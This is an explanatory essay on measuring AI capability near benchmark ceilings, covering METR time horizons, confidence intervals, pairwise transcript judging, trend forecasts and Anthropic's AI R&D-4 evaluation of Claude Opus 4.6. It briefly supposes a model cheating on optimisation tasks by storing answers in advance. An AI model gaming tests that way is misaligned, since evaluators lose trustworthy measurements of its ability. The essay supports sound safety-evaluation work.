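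### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method turns the whole profile into one number, the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had horizons of around 110 minutes.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people succeed in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know less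 about each task than professionals know about their own work.

The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the logistic curve to the passes and failures, with times in place of ability and difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets the slope. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the model's results most probable. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 related tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

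The 50% horizon is simply h, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as 80%:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon exactly at the 64-hour threshold has an 80% horizon of about 24 hours if its log odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length. If they fall by only 0.4, roughly the slope in METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 6 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time.

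As METR explained in a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, a horizon measures the human labour that a model can replace at a given success rate, and models usually finish much faster than people. These figures therefore don't show how long a model can work alone.

The last step is to calculate the 95% confidence interval. METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having chosen different tasks. It draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

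A bootstrap gives no interval, not even a lower limit, when a model passes everything. Every sample drawn from a perfect record is also perfect, so every estimate is infinite. The earlier lower bound on the pass rate, 55% for five passes out of five, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on resampling.

Even if a model fails a few tasks, the upper end of its 95% interval can still be infinite. Suppose its only failures fall in three of METR's 79 task families. About 4.7% of the new samples will leave out all three families, so the model has no failures in those samples and the estimates from them are infinite. Because more than 2.5% of the estimates are infinite, the upper end of the 95% interval is too.

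### Lopsided intervals

METR's intervals for strong models stretch much further up than down.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Distance down | Distance up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 2.7 times | 4.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (corrected) | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 times | 3.4 times |

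METR fixed a mistake in its fitting method on 3 March 2026 and replaced its earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, with the corrected one. The interval is lopsided around both estimates. From 14.5 hours, it extends down by a factor of 2.9 and up by a factor of 4.6.

The lower ends of the ranges are based on many tasks that the models passed. The upper ends depend on a handful of failures on long tasks and on the shape of the curve beyond those tasks, because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The upper ends are also a poor way to rank the models, since Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper limit, 55 hours against 66.

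The interval for Mythos Preview ends at 55 hours, but this therefore doesn't show that the model is below the running example's 64-hour threshold. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary with a different draw from the existing tasks. None of those tasks is 64 hours long, so the bootstrap can't measure how the model would do on tasks of that length. These intervals also predate the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026.

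The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%, a modest increase for intervals that already span a factor of six or more.

METR still takes its intervals seriously, and wrote of Opus 4.5's range in its January note that "we mean those error bars". Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

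### How failing easy tasks can raise the estimate

When the slope is fixed, any extra failure lowers the estimated horizon. METR fits a separate slope for each model, so an extra failure can raise the estimate.

Suppose an evaluator knows only that a model passes 98% of one-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks. In log odds, those rates are 3.89 and 0.85, a drop of 0.76 for each of the four doublings in task length. If the decline continues at that rate, the log odds reach zero, a 50% chance of passing, 1.1 doublings above 16 hours. The model's horizon is then about 35 hours.

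A second model might do worse on the easy tasks, passing 90% of them, and equally well on the hard ones. Its log odds would start at 2.20 and fall by only 0.34 per doubling, reaching zero 2.5 doublings above 16 hours. Its horizon would therefore be 91 hours, which is above the 64-hour threshold, even though the stronger model's horizon is below it.

This happens because the 50% point lies beyond the hardest tasks, where the evaluator has to extrapolate the curve. If the test had included 64-hour tasks, their results would have constrained the curve.

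Maximum likelihood makes the effect worse because it penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on a task, a failure there lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. This penalty can favour a flatter curve, which allows for occasional failures on easy tasks and crosses 50% later.

This is why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR counted the model's failures on short tasks as passes. The same change nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. METR found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the suite's ceiling.

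The mistake that METR corrected in March worked in a similar way. Its fitting method had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat and moved the 50% point outwards for strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed more failures on easy tasks, some gave all models the same slope, and some smoothed the observed pass rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable choices differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard method, by up to 35%. The method with a common slope, which had best predicted results on unseen task families, gave a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

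Errors in the human times also raise the estimated horizons. To estimate the effect, METR added random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. The standard estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the common-slope estimate to 7 hours 51 minutes. The agreement between the two is encouraging, but METR warns against relying on these figures, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

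These checks make a horizon of 7 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 more credible than one near the top of its interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its alternative curves mostly give similar estimates because they all fit the same results, so their agreement is weak evidence about tasks longer than any the model attempted.

### Difficulty beyond the longest task

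Extending the curve also requires that each doubling of human time keeps adding the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian checked this within METR's suite. They estimated each task's difficulty from its human time, its family, and the results of all the AI models that attempted it. They fitted the relationship between difficulty and human time with a curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell, rather than a straight line in the logarithm of human time.

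Apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the result was close to a straight line. In that stretch, a small gain in ability lets a model complete many more tasks and multiplies its horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The new curves predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch gives no reason to revise the estimates for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

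A flat stretch can exist in a range full of tasks without standing out in the usual fit. Nguyen and Fithian describe how difficulty might level off or climb steeply beyond one day, and point out that checks based on a straight-line fit would not detect either. In the running example, this made the difference between a 98% and a 6% probability of having crossed the threshold.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting ability without converting it to hours. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published horizons. An evaluator who only wants to know whether one model is stronger than another can use the ability score and ignore the human times. A threshold stated in hours still needs the conversion, and the evidence for it stops at 30 hours. That evidence may be even weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a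 low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

### What correct answers reveal

Two models may both pass a task even though one goes straight to a solution and the other makes several false starts. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions tested whether these differences can reveal ability above a ceiling. They used transcripts, the full records of what the models wrote and did.

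The researchers created artificial ceilings from old results so they could check the answers. They grouped models by half-year of release and used the previous group as the reference for each group of new models. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all answered it correctly. The researchers then tried to predict the new models' abilities from correct transcripts on saturated questions alone, and compared the predictions with results on the remaining, harder questions.

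They tried four methods on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the reference group.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Countable features, such as length, hedging words and tool use | 0.86 |
| Numerical representation of the text | 1.01 |
| AI judge scores one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
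| AI judge compares two transcripts and picks the more capable model | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging, the last method, cut the error by a factor of 5.3. It typically missed by about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. It was the only method whose forecasts were significantly better than the baseline's once the study took their uncertainty into account. The improvement was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or maths.

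The study converts these comparisons into an ability estimate by assuming that the log odds of the judge preferring one model rise in proportion to its lead in ability over the other. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how much the log odds change per unit of ability. Suppose they change by 1 per unit, and the judge prefers the new model to a reference model three times out of four. The odds are then 3 to 1 and the log odds about 1.1, so the new model is about 1.1 units stronger.

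This scale also has a ceiling, because the odds would be infinite if the judge preferred the new model every time. The study prevents this by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every count, much as Wright did for perfect exam papers. Over the range it tested, though, pairwise judging was the only method that did not get less accurate as new models outperformed the strongest reference model by more.

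The factor of 5.3 overstates the judges' skill, because the baseline assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. In coding, the study's overall ability estimates for the early 2026 models are about one unit higher on average than for the late 2025 models, and they differ little from one another. An evaluator who had correctly forecast that average gain and given every new model the same ability would have had a squared error of roughly 0.1, compared with the judges' 0.11. In that case, the judges mainly detected a general improvement without being told about it, which is still useful when nobody knows how large the next improvement will be.

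The judges can also be swayed by style. In one example from the study, two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a quantum system. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer in both orders of presentation because it included a derivation, but missed an error in that derivation. The verdict was right, since GLM-5.2 was the stronger model, but a weaker model that had learned to write long derivations might have won the same comparison.

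The judges did much worse on the first reasoning models, released in early 2025. In maths, they placed these models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models released in the same half-year. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. For a safety decision, underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it, and the judges underestimated these models just when ability had jumped.

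Another difficulty is that developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning, and removing it roughly tripled or quadrupled the judges' error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models that the study tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the running example, a second source of evidence of this kind could change the conclusion. Suppose judges estimate the model's horizon at 32 hours, with a standard error of one doubling, and the evaluator treats this estimate as independent of the marks. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold then falls from 55% to about 25%. If the judges estimate 128 hours instead, it rises to 78%. These shifts are justified only if the evaluator has good reason to believe that the judges' error is as small as one doubling, and the early 2025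 results give little support for that after a major change in training.

### Scores without a maximum

On some tasks, evaluators can rank two successful attempts without a judge. If the goal is to make a program run faster, they can record how many times faster it became. A model that achieves a 40-fold speed-up has done better than one that achieves 10-fold, even if both pass a test that asks for fivefold.

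METR's time horizon discards this information because it reduces every attempt to a pass or a fail. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of the RE-Bench problems described earlier. A later model can't improve on that pass rate, although it could still find faster solutions.

The gain from keeping the score can be calculated. Suppose that each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its typical speed-up by 1.4, or half a doubling, and that luck spreads the results with a standard deviation of one doubling. The information from one such task is:

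information = (rise in score per doubling of ability / standard deviation of the score)²

The open-ended task gives 0.5², or 0.25, units of information about a model. A pass-or-fail task with a slope of 1 also gives 0.25 units about a model whose horizon equals the task's length, but only 0.018 about a model four doublings stronger. The open-ended task still gives 0.25 units about stronger models, as long as better models keep finding faster solutions. Five such tasks would locate a model's horizon to within about 0.9 doublings, whether it was 16 hours or 256.

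Speed-ups also have a limit, however. If 5% of a program's running time comes from steps that no one can shorten, the largest possible speed-up is 20-fold. Scores from different strong models would then bunch just below 20, and the test would again have a ceiling, but with no score of 100% to reveal it. Experts can sometimes calculate such a limit in advance. When they can't, similar scores from models that differ on other tests are a warning sign.

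A large score can also come from a single trick. One clever change may make a program 50 times faster, or the model may store the answers in advance instead of computing them. The evaluator should check the fastest solutions for cheating and average the logarithms of the speed-ups, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate the average. Using several unrelated programs also helps, though a model that is good at optimisation in general, as Opus 4.6 seems to be, could do very well on all of them and still be weak at other parts of AI research.

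Even when a 40-fold speed-up is genuine, the evaluator needs to know what experts achieve in 16 hours, 64 hours or longer to tell whether the model has crossed a threshold stated in human working time. If the best expert reaches 10-fold after 64 hours and no one has worked on the problem for longer, a 40-fold result shows that the model beat 64 hours of expert work on this problem, but not how many more hours an expert would have needed to match it.

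## What the trend across successive models adds

So far, the main prior in the running example, a best guess of 8 hours with a standard deviation of 2 doublings, has been an assumption. Evaluators usually have better evidence, because most models have predecessors that failed enough tasks to be measured.

### From the last measured model to a forecast

Suppose the last model below the ceiling had a horizon of 8 hours, horizons double every 3.6 months, and the new model comes out 6 months later. On the scale of doublings, the forecast is:

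new ability = last measured ability + months elapsed / doubling time

That gives 3 + 6/3.6, or 4.7, which is a horizon of about 25 hours.

The forecast has at least three sources of error. First, the 8 hours is an estimate. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on its enlarged suite ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. Second, individual models land above or below the trend, here by an assumed 0.7 doublings. Third, the doubling time could be anywhere from 3 to 4.4 months, which adds about 0.3 doublings of error over half a year. If the three errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.9 doublings. The calculations below round this up to 1.

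Under a hard ceiling at 16 hours, the forecast gives these results for the 64-hour threshold.

| Doubling time | Forecast horizon | Standard deviation (doublings) | Chance of full marks | Above the threshold, before | Above the threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25 hours | 1 | 75% | 9% | 12% |
| 3.6 months | 25 hours | 1.5 | 67% | 19% | 28% |
| 7 months | 14.5 hours | 1 | 44% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
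| 7 months | 14.5 hours | 1.5 | 46% | 8% | 17% |

In the first row, the Bayes factor is only 1.4 because the evaluator expected full marks. With a doubling time of 7 months, full marks are more surprising, so the factor rises to 2.3. The posterior is still lower, because the threshold is further from the forecast. The size of the error matters about as much as the doubling time.

An evaluator who considers the two doubling times equally likely and uses a standard deviation of 1 ends at 9%. Full marks also raise the probability of the faster pace from 50% to 63%.

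The forecast gets less accurate as the last measurement gets older. Suppose another model arrives six months later and also gets full marks. A year has now passed since anyone measured a horizon, and at 3.6 months per doubling the forecast is 81 hours, with an error of about 1.1 doublings. The test result raises the probability that the model is above the threshold only from 62% to 63%, so the evaluator is relying almost entirely on the trend.

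### Counting a result twice

The forecast has to exclude the new model's own score. An evaluator could easily include it by mistake, for example by plotting an estimated horizon for the new model on the chart, refitting the line and taking the prior from that line. Updating on the perfect score would then count it twice.

With a hard ceiling, counting the same full marks twice doesn't change the estimate, because the second count only rules out abilities that the first had already ruled out. With the soft ceiling (a slope of 1 and five independent tasks), double counting inflates the probability of having crossed the threshold. Starting from the 25-hour forecast, five passes raise that probability from 9% to 30%, but treating them as ten raises it to 49%.

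If the evaluator takes the doubling time from a published trend that already includes the model being tested, that model's own result can also influence the forecast. Fitting the trend only to models released earlier avoids this. A composite index is a safe source for the forecast only if it excludes the saturated test.

Errors shared by the forecast and the ceiling are harder to remove. Both depend on the same estimates of how long tasks take people. If every task really takes half as long as the evaluator thinks, the last model's horizon was 4 hours and the top rung is at 8 hours, while the threshold remains at 64. Full marks are as likely as before, so the evaluator can't detect the error from the score, but the posterior should be 1.3% instead of 12%.

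The pace is less sensitive to such errors than the starting point is. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis of METR's human times. In the running example, a 10% change in the doubling time puts the posterior between 10% and 16%. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might matter more and that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

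### Which doubling time

METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it recalculated the doubling time over several periods. The last column applies the new figures to the running example, with an error of one doubling.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Above the threshold, after full marks |
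|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 4% |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 8% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 20% |

The first row uses old results for the oldest models, which METR did not retest. The pace since 2023 rose because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for newer models went up. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The forecast therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks and starting year, which are unrelated to the new model.

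The evidence for exponential growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. In 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It has seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the exponential shape.

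The finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI is a reason to distrust trends that start too early. GPT-4's horizon was in that range, so some of the growth since 2023 may have required little improvement in ability. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 are both above it, with horizons of 60 and 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. Anthropic released them nine months apart, which implies one doubling every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this estimate doesn't depend on growth within the 2-to-30-minute range.

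The 3.6 months in the running example matches METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added the much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the exponential trend continues at that rate, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

This counts against a reasonable prediction from earlier in the year. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months and predicted that it would lengthen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and could no longer grow so fast. In one of its scenarios, the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. The slowdown had not appeared by November, though it may still come.

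### Where models landed when harder tasks arrived

Expanding a test suite makes it possible to check estimates made near the old ceiling. No model had a perfect score on METR's original suite, but the January expansion more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer, and estimates for the strongest models could improve the most as a result.

| Model | Old estimate (95% interval) | New estimate (95% interval) | Change in doublings |
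|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | +0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | +0.63 |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes (44 to 144) | 101 minutes (58 to 170) | +0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | +0.10 |

All five estimates rose, as would be expected if the old suite had slightly understated strong models. But the rises were small, and each new estimate stayed within the model's old interval. Opus 4.5 was nearest the ceiling, and the longer tasks lowered the top of its interval from 21 hours to 12. This supports METR's informal judgement that the top of the old interval was too high.

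This was a fairly weak check because the old and new estimates share much of their evidence. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, and those 155 make up two thirds of the enlarged suite. Errors in METR's estimates of task length could also have affected both the old and new results.

The November expansion is a harder test, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had come much closer to the limit of the previous suite. The direct comparison would be between each model's horizons on the old and new tasks. The GPT-6 Astra result gives a rougher indication. A working week is about 40 hours, or 1.3 doublings above METR's May estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would take just under five months, and Epoch AI was testing Astra on its own work by October.

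Astra's reported horizon of a working week is about what one would expect if Mythos's horizon had been near 16 hours. If Mythos's horizon had been 55 hours, the top of its interval, then Astra, a leading model several months newer, would have a shorter one. That is possible, since the two models come from different developers and the working week is a rounded, second-hand figure. Still, Astra's reported horizon is some evidence against the view that a model at a test's ceiling must be far above it.

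### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR had to write harder tasks to keep its trend going. Another approach is to combine existing benchmarks, so that new ones take over as old ones saturate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single capability scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then uses the same logistic curve as before to predict the model's expected score instead of its chance of passing. Epoch fits all these values together to reproduce the table of scores as closely as possible. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To see how a new benchmark takes over from an old one for these models, suppose the old one has a difficulty of 150 and the new one 165, both with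 a slope of 0.25.

| Model | Index | Expected score, old benchmark | Expected score, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 98% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 95% | 32% |

The gaps between the models are small enough to be noise on the old benchmark but about 12 points each on the new one, so the ranking depends on the new benchmark even if the old one is kept.

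Models that take both benchmarks show how much harder the new one is. A score of 95% on the old benchmark corresponds to log odds of 3, and a score of 32% on the new one to log odds of −0.75. Dividing the difference of 3.75 by the slope of 0.25 shows that the new benchmark is 15 points harder. Linking benchmarks in a chain requires some models that fail part of both. If every model that took the new benchmark had scored 100% on the old one, the difference in difficulty would have no upper limit, for the same reason that a perfect record has no finite estimate.

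It also needs all the benchmarks to measure roughly the same ability, and Lee's breakdown by subject shows that they do so only loosely. Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's six-point gap between subjects is larger than the four points separating the three models overall. An evaluator with a threshold for hacking or automated research should therefore want a forecast from the software benchmarks, even though it would be noisier because it uses fewer tests.

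The distances between models on the index also depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would still rank the models but would no longer fix how far apart they are. A steady rise of ten points a year is therefore partly a product of the formula. Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate the models of the day, and new tests may cover a narrower or wider range of ability than old ones. The index relies on the assumed curve shape to distinguish such a change in range from a change in the pace of progress.

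Nguyen and Fithian see the index as a trade-off. Epoch can include many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to human time, but the units are harder to interpret. To use the index for the 64-hour threshold, an evaluator has to convert it into hours using earlier models that have both measurements. Donahue's forecast for Mythos used much the same method. The conversion gives a prior for the new model that doesn't depend on its performance on the saturated ladder, which makes the prior quite useful even if it is off by a factor of two or more.

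### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

Any forecast from a trend assumes that the pace has not changed since the last measurement. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives reason to doubt that assumption. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

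The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', which would explain the gap. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

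In the running example, suppose the 3.6-month doubling time describes the period before the change. If progress has since been 1.4 times as fast, the posterior after full marks is 28% instead of 12%. If it has been 1.9 times as fast, the posterior is 57%.

An evaluator should hesitate to multiply the two figures, though, because the 3.6 months comes from METR's November update, which covers recent models and so may already include any acceleration. It also equals the 109 days that METR had found on its original suite for models since 2024. On that comparison, time horizons show no acceleration, while Anthropic's index shows a near doubling. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the time-horizon trend follows leading public models from every developer and the suites have changed. But the pace an evaluator gets depends on which scale they use and whose models they include.

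In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025.

If AI is causing the acceleration, the pace may keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much researchers' labour would have to speed up for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to rise by the square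 of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

The squaring rule is a simplification and the staff reports are informal, so the agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence. But the argument does show why a constant doubling time is a fragile assumption. Better models could speed up research further, while a shortage of computing power or good ideas could slow it down again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but also that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

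In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Smooth progress or jumps

The forecast error of 1 doubling assumes that the new model is an ordinary next step in the trend. The evidence for smooth progress is that METR's time horizons have long grown exponentially, and that its estimates changed little when it enlarged its task suite.

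Some apparent jumps also come from the timing of releases. Mowshowitz observes that public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace and a single step up at Mythos. Adding the unreleased models in METR's assessment makes the step much harder to see, and a steady acceleration fits better. A developer may improve its models every few weeks but release one only twice a year, so outsiders see the progress as sudden jumps. Evaluators inside the company can test the intermediate versions. This shortens the gap since the last measurement, which reduces the forecast error with less effort than writing new tasks.

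However, changes in training methods have broken trends before. The judges in the transcript study badly underestimated the first reasoning models because nothing in the earlier generation resembled them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, had not accelerated in the same way, although the comparison relied on only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A new training method may therefore cause a jump on some skills and leave others on trend. A one-off increase in model size could also cause a single jump in scores without changing the pace of progress afterwards.

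An evaluator can combine the two views in one prior, giving 90% of the weight to the 25-hour forecast and 10% to a jump of two further doublings, which would put the model at about 100 hours. If the model then gets full marks under the hard ceiling, the probability that it has crossed the threshold is 20%, compared with 12% if the prior leaves out the jump. The probability that a jump happened rises only from 10% to 13%. Because that estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, the evaluator should set the jump's weight from what is known about how the developer trained the model. A weight of 10% may be too high for a minor update to an existing model and is probably too low for the first model from a new training method.

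### The record of past forecasts

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a useful test because it started from METR's trend and gave a range. In January, Cotra noted that the long-run pace implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If the error was normally distributed when measured in doublings, its standard deviation was 0.84, close to the 1 in the running example.

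Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought it "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, one working week, is right at the upper end of the January range. It is 0.7 doublings above the central forecast, which is an ordinary error for a single forecast.

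But other forecasts have missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that allowing six to 18 months for what they expected in six would have worked fairly well. Todd's own figures, meant as a continuation of the trend, were also too low. The acceleration at Anthropic also surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

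An evaluator could respond by raising the forecast. In the running example, adding half a doubling raises it from 25 to 36 hours, and the posterior after full marks from 12% to 23%. However, a recent doubling time may already include part of this correction, because many of the low forecasts came from people using the older, slower pace.

The misses also overlap, since forecasters who all failed to expect the same burst of progress made something closer to one mistake than to dozens, and a burst can end. Widening the forecast's error is easier to defend than shifting the forecast far upward, because the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the next surprise will be in the same direction as the last. With a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the original 25-hour forecast gives 28%.

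## A worked case: Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior AI researcher. The model had passed most of the tests Anthropic had built to rule this out, so the company had to judge it on other evidence.

### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic called the threshold AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 adds that doing most of the researcher's short tasks isn't enough, because the job takes robust competence over long projects.

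Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard that it already applied to Opus 4.6. The company would also have had to make a written case identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

The tests came in two suites. In the first, the model had to improve machine-learning code or build something from a specification. The second consisted of scaled-down research projects.

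| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6's best result | Expert time the mark represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code ("kernels") | 100-fold | 190-fold (427-fold with experimental tools) | between 1 and 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, medium version | error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 | 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 (missed) | – |
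| Building tools that help a weaker model play a text game | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions | 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% (missed) | 40 hours |
| Second suite, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.612 | – |

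Most of the marks represent a day's work or less. A junior researcher has projects that last a week or longer, so a model could reach nearly all these marks and still be well short of the threshold.

Anthropic described the first suite as saturated or close to it and said it would stop using it, but Opus 4.6 had fallen short on the compiler task, one of the longest. A failure on a hard task is usually more informative than several passes on easier ones. Still, one task is weak evidence, and the model handled two thirds of the complex cases.

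Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attributes the second suite's mark of 0.6 to the judgement of the suite's designer. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold, while a score above it only called for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Anthropic had judged that model below the threshold too.

### The 427-fold speed-up

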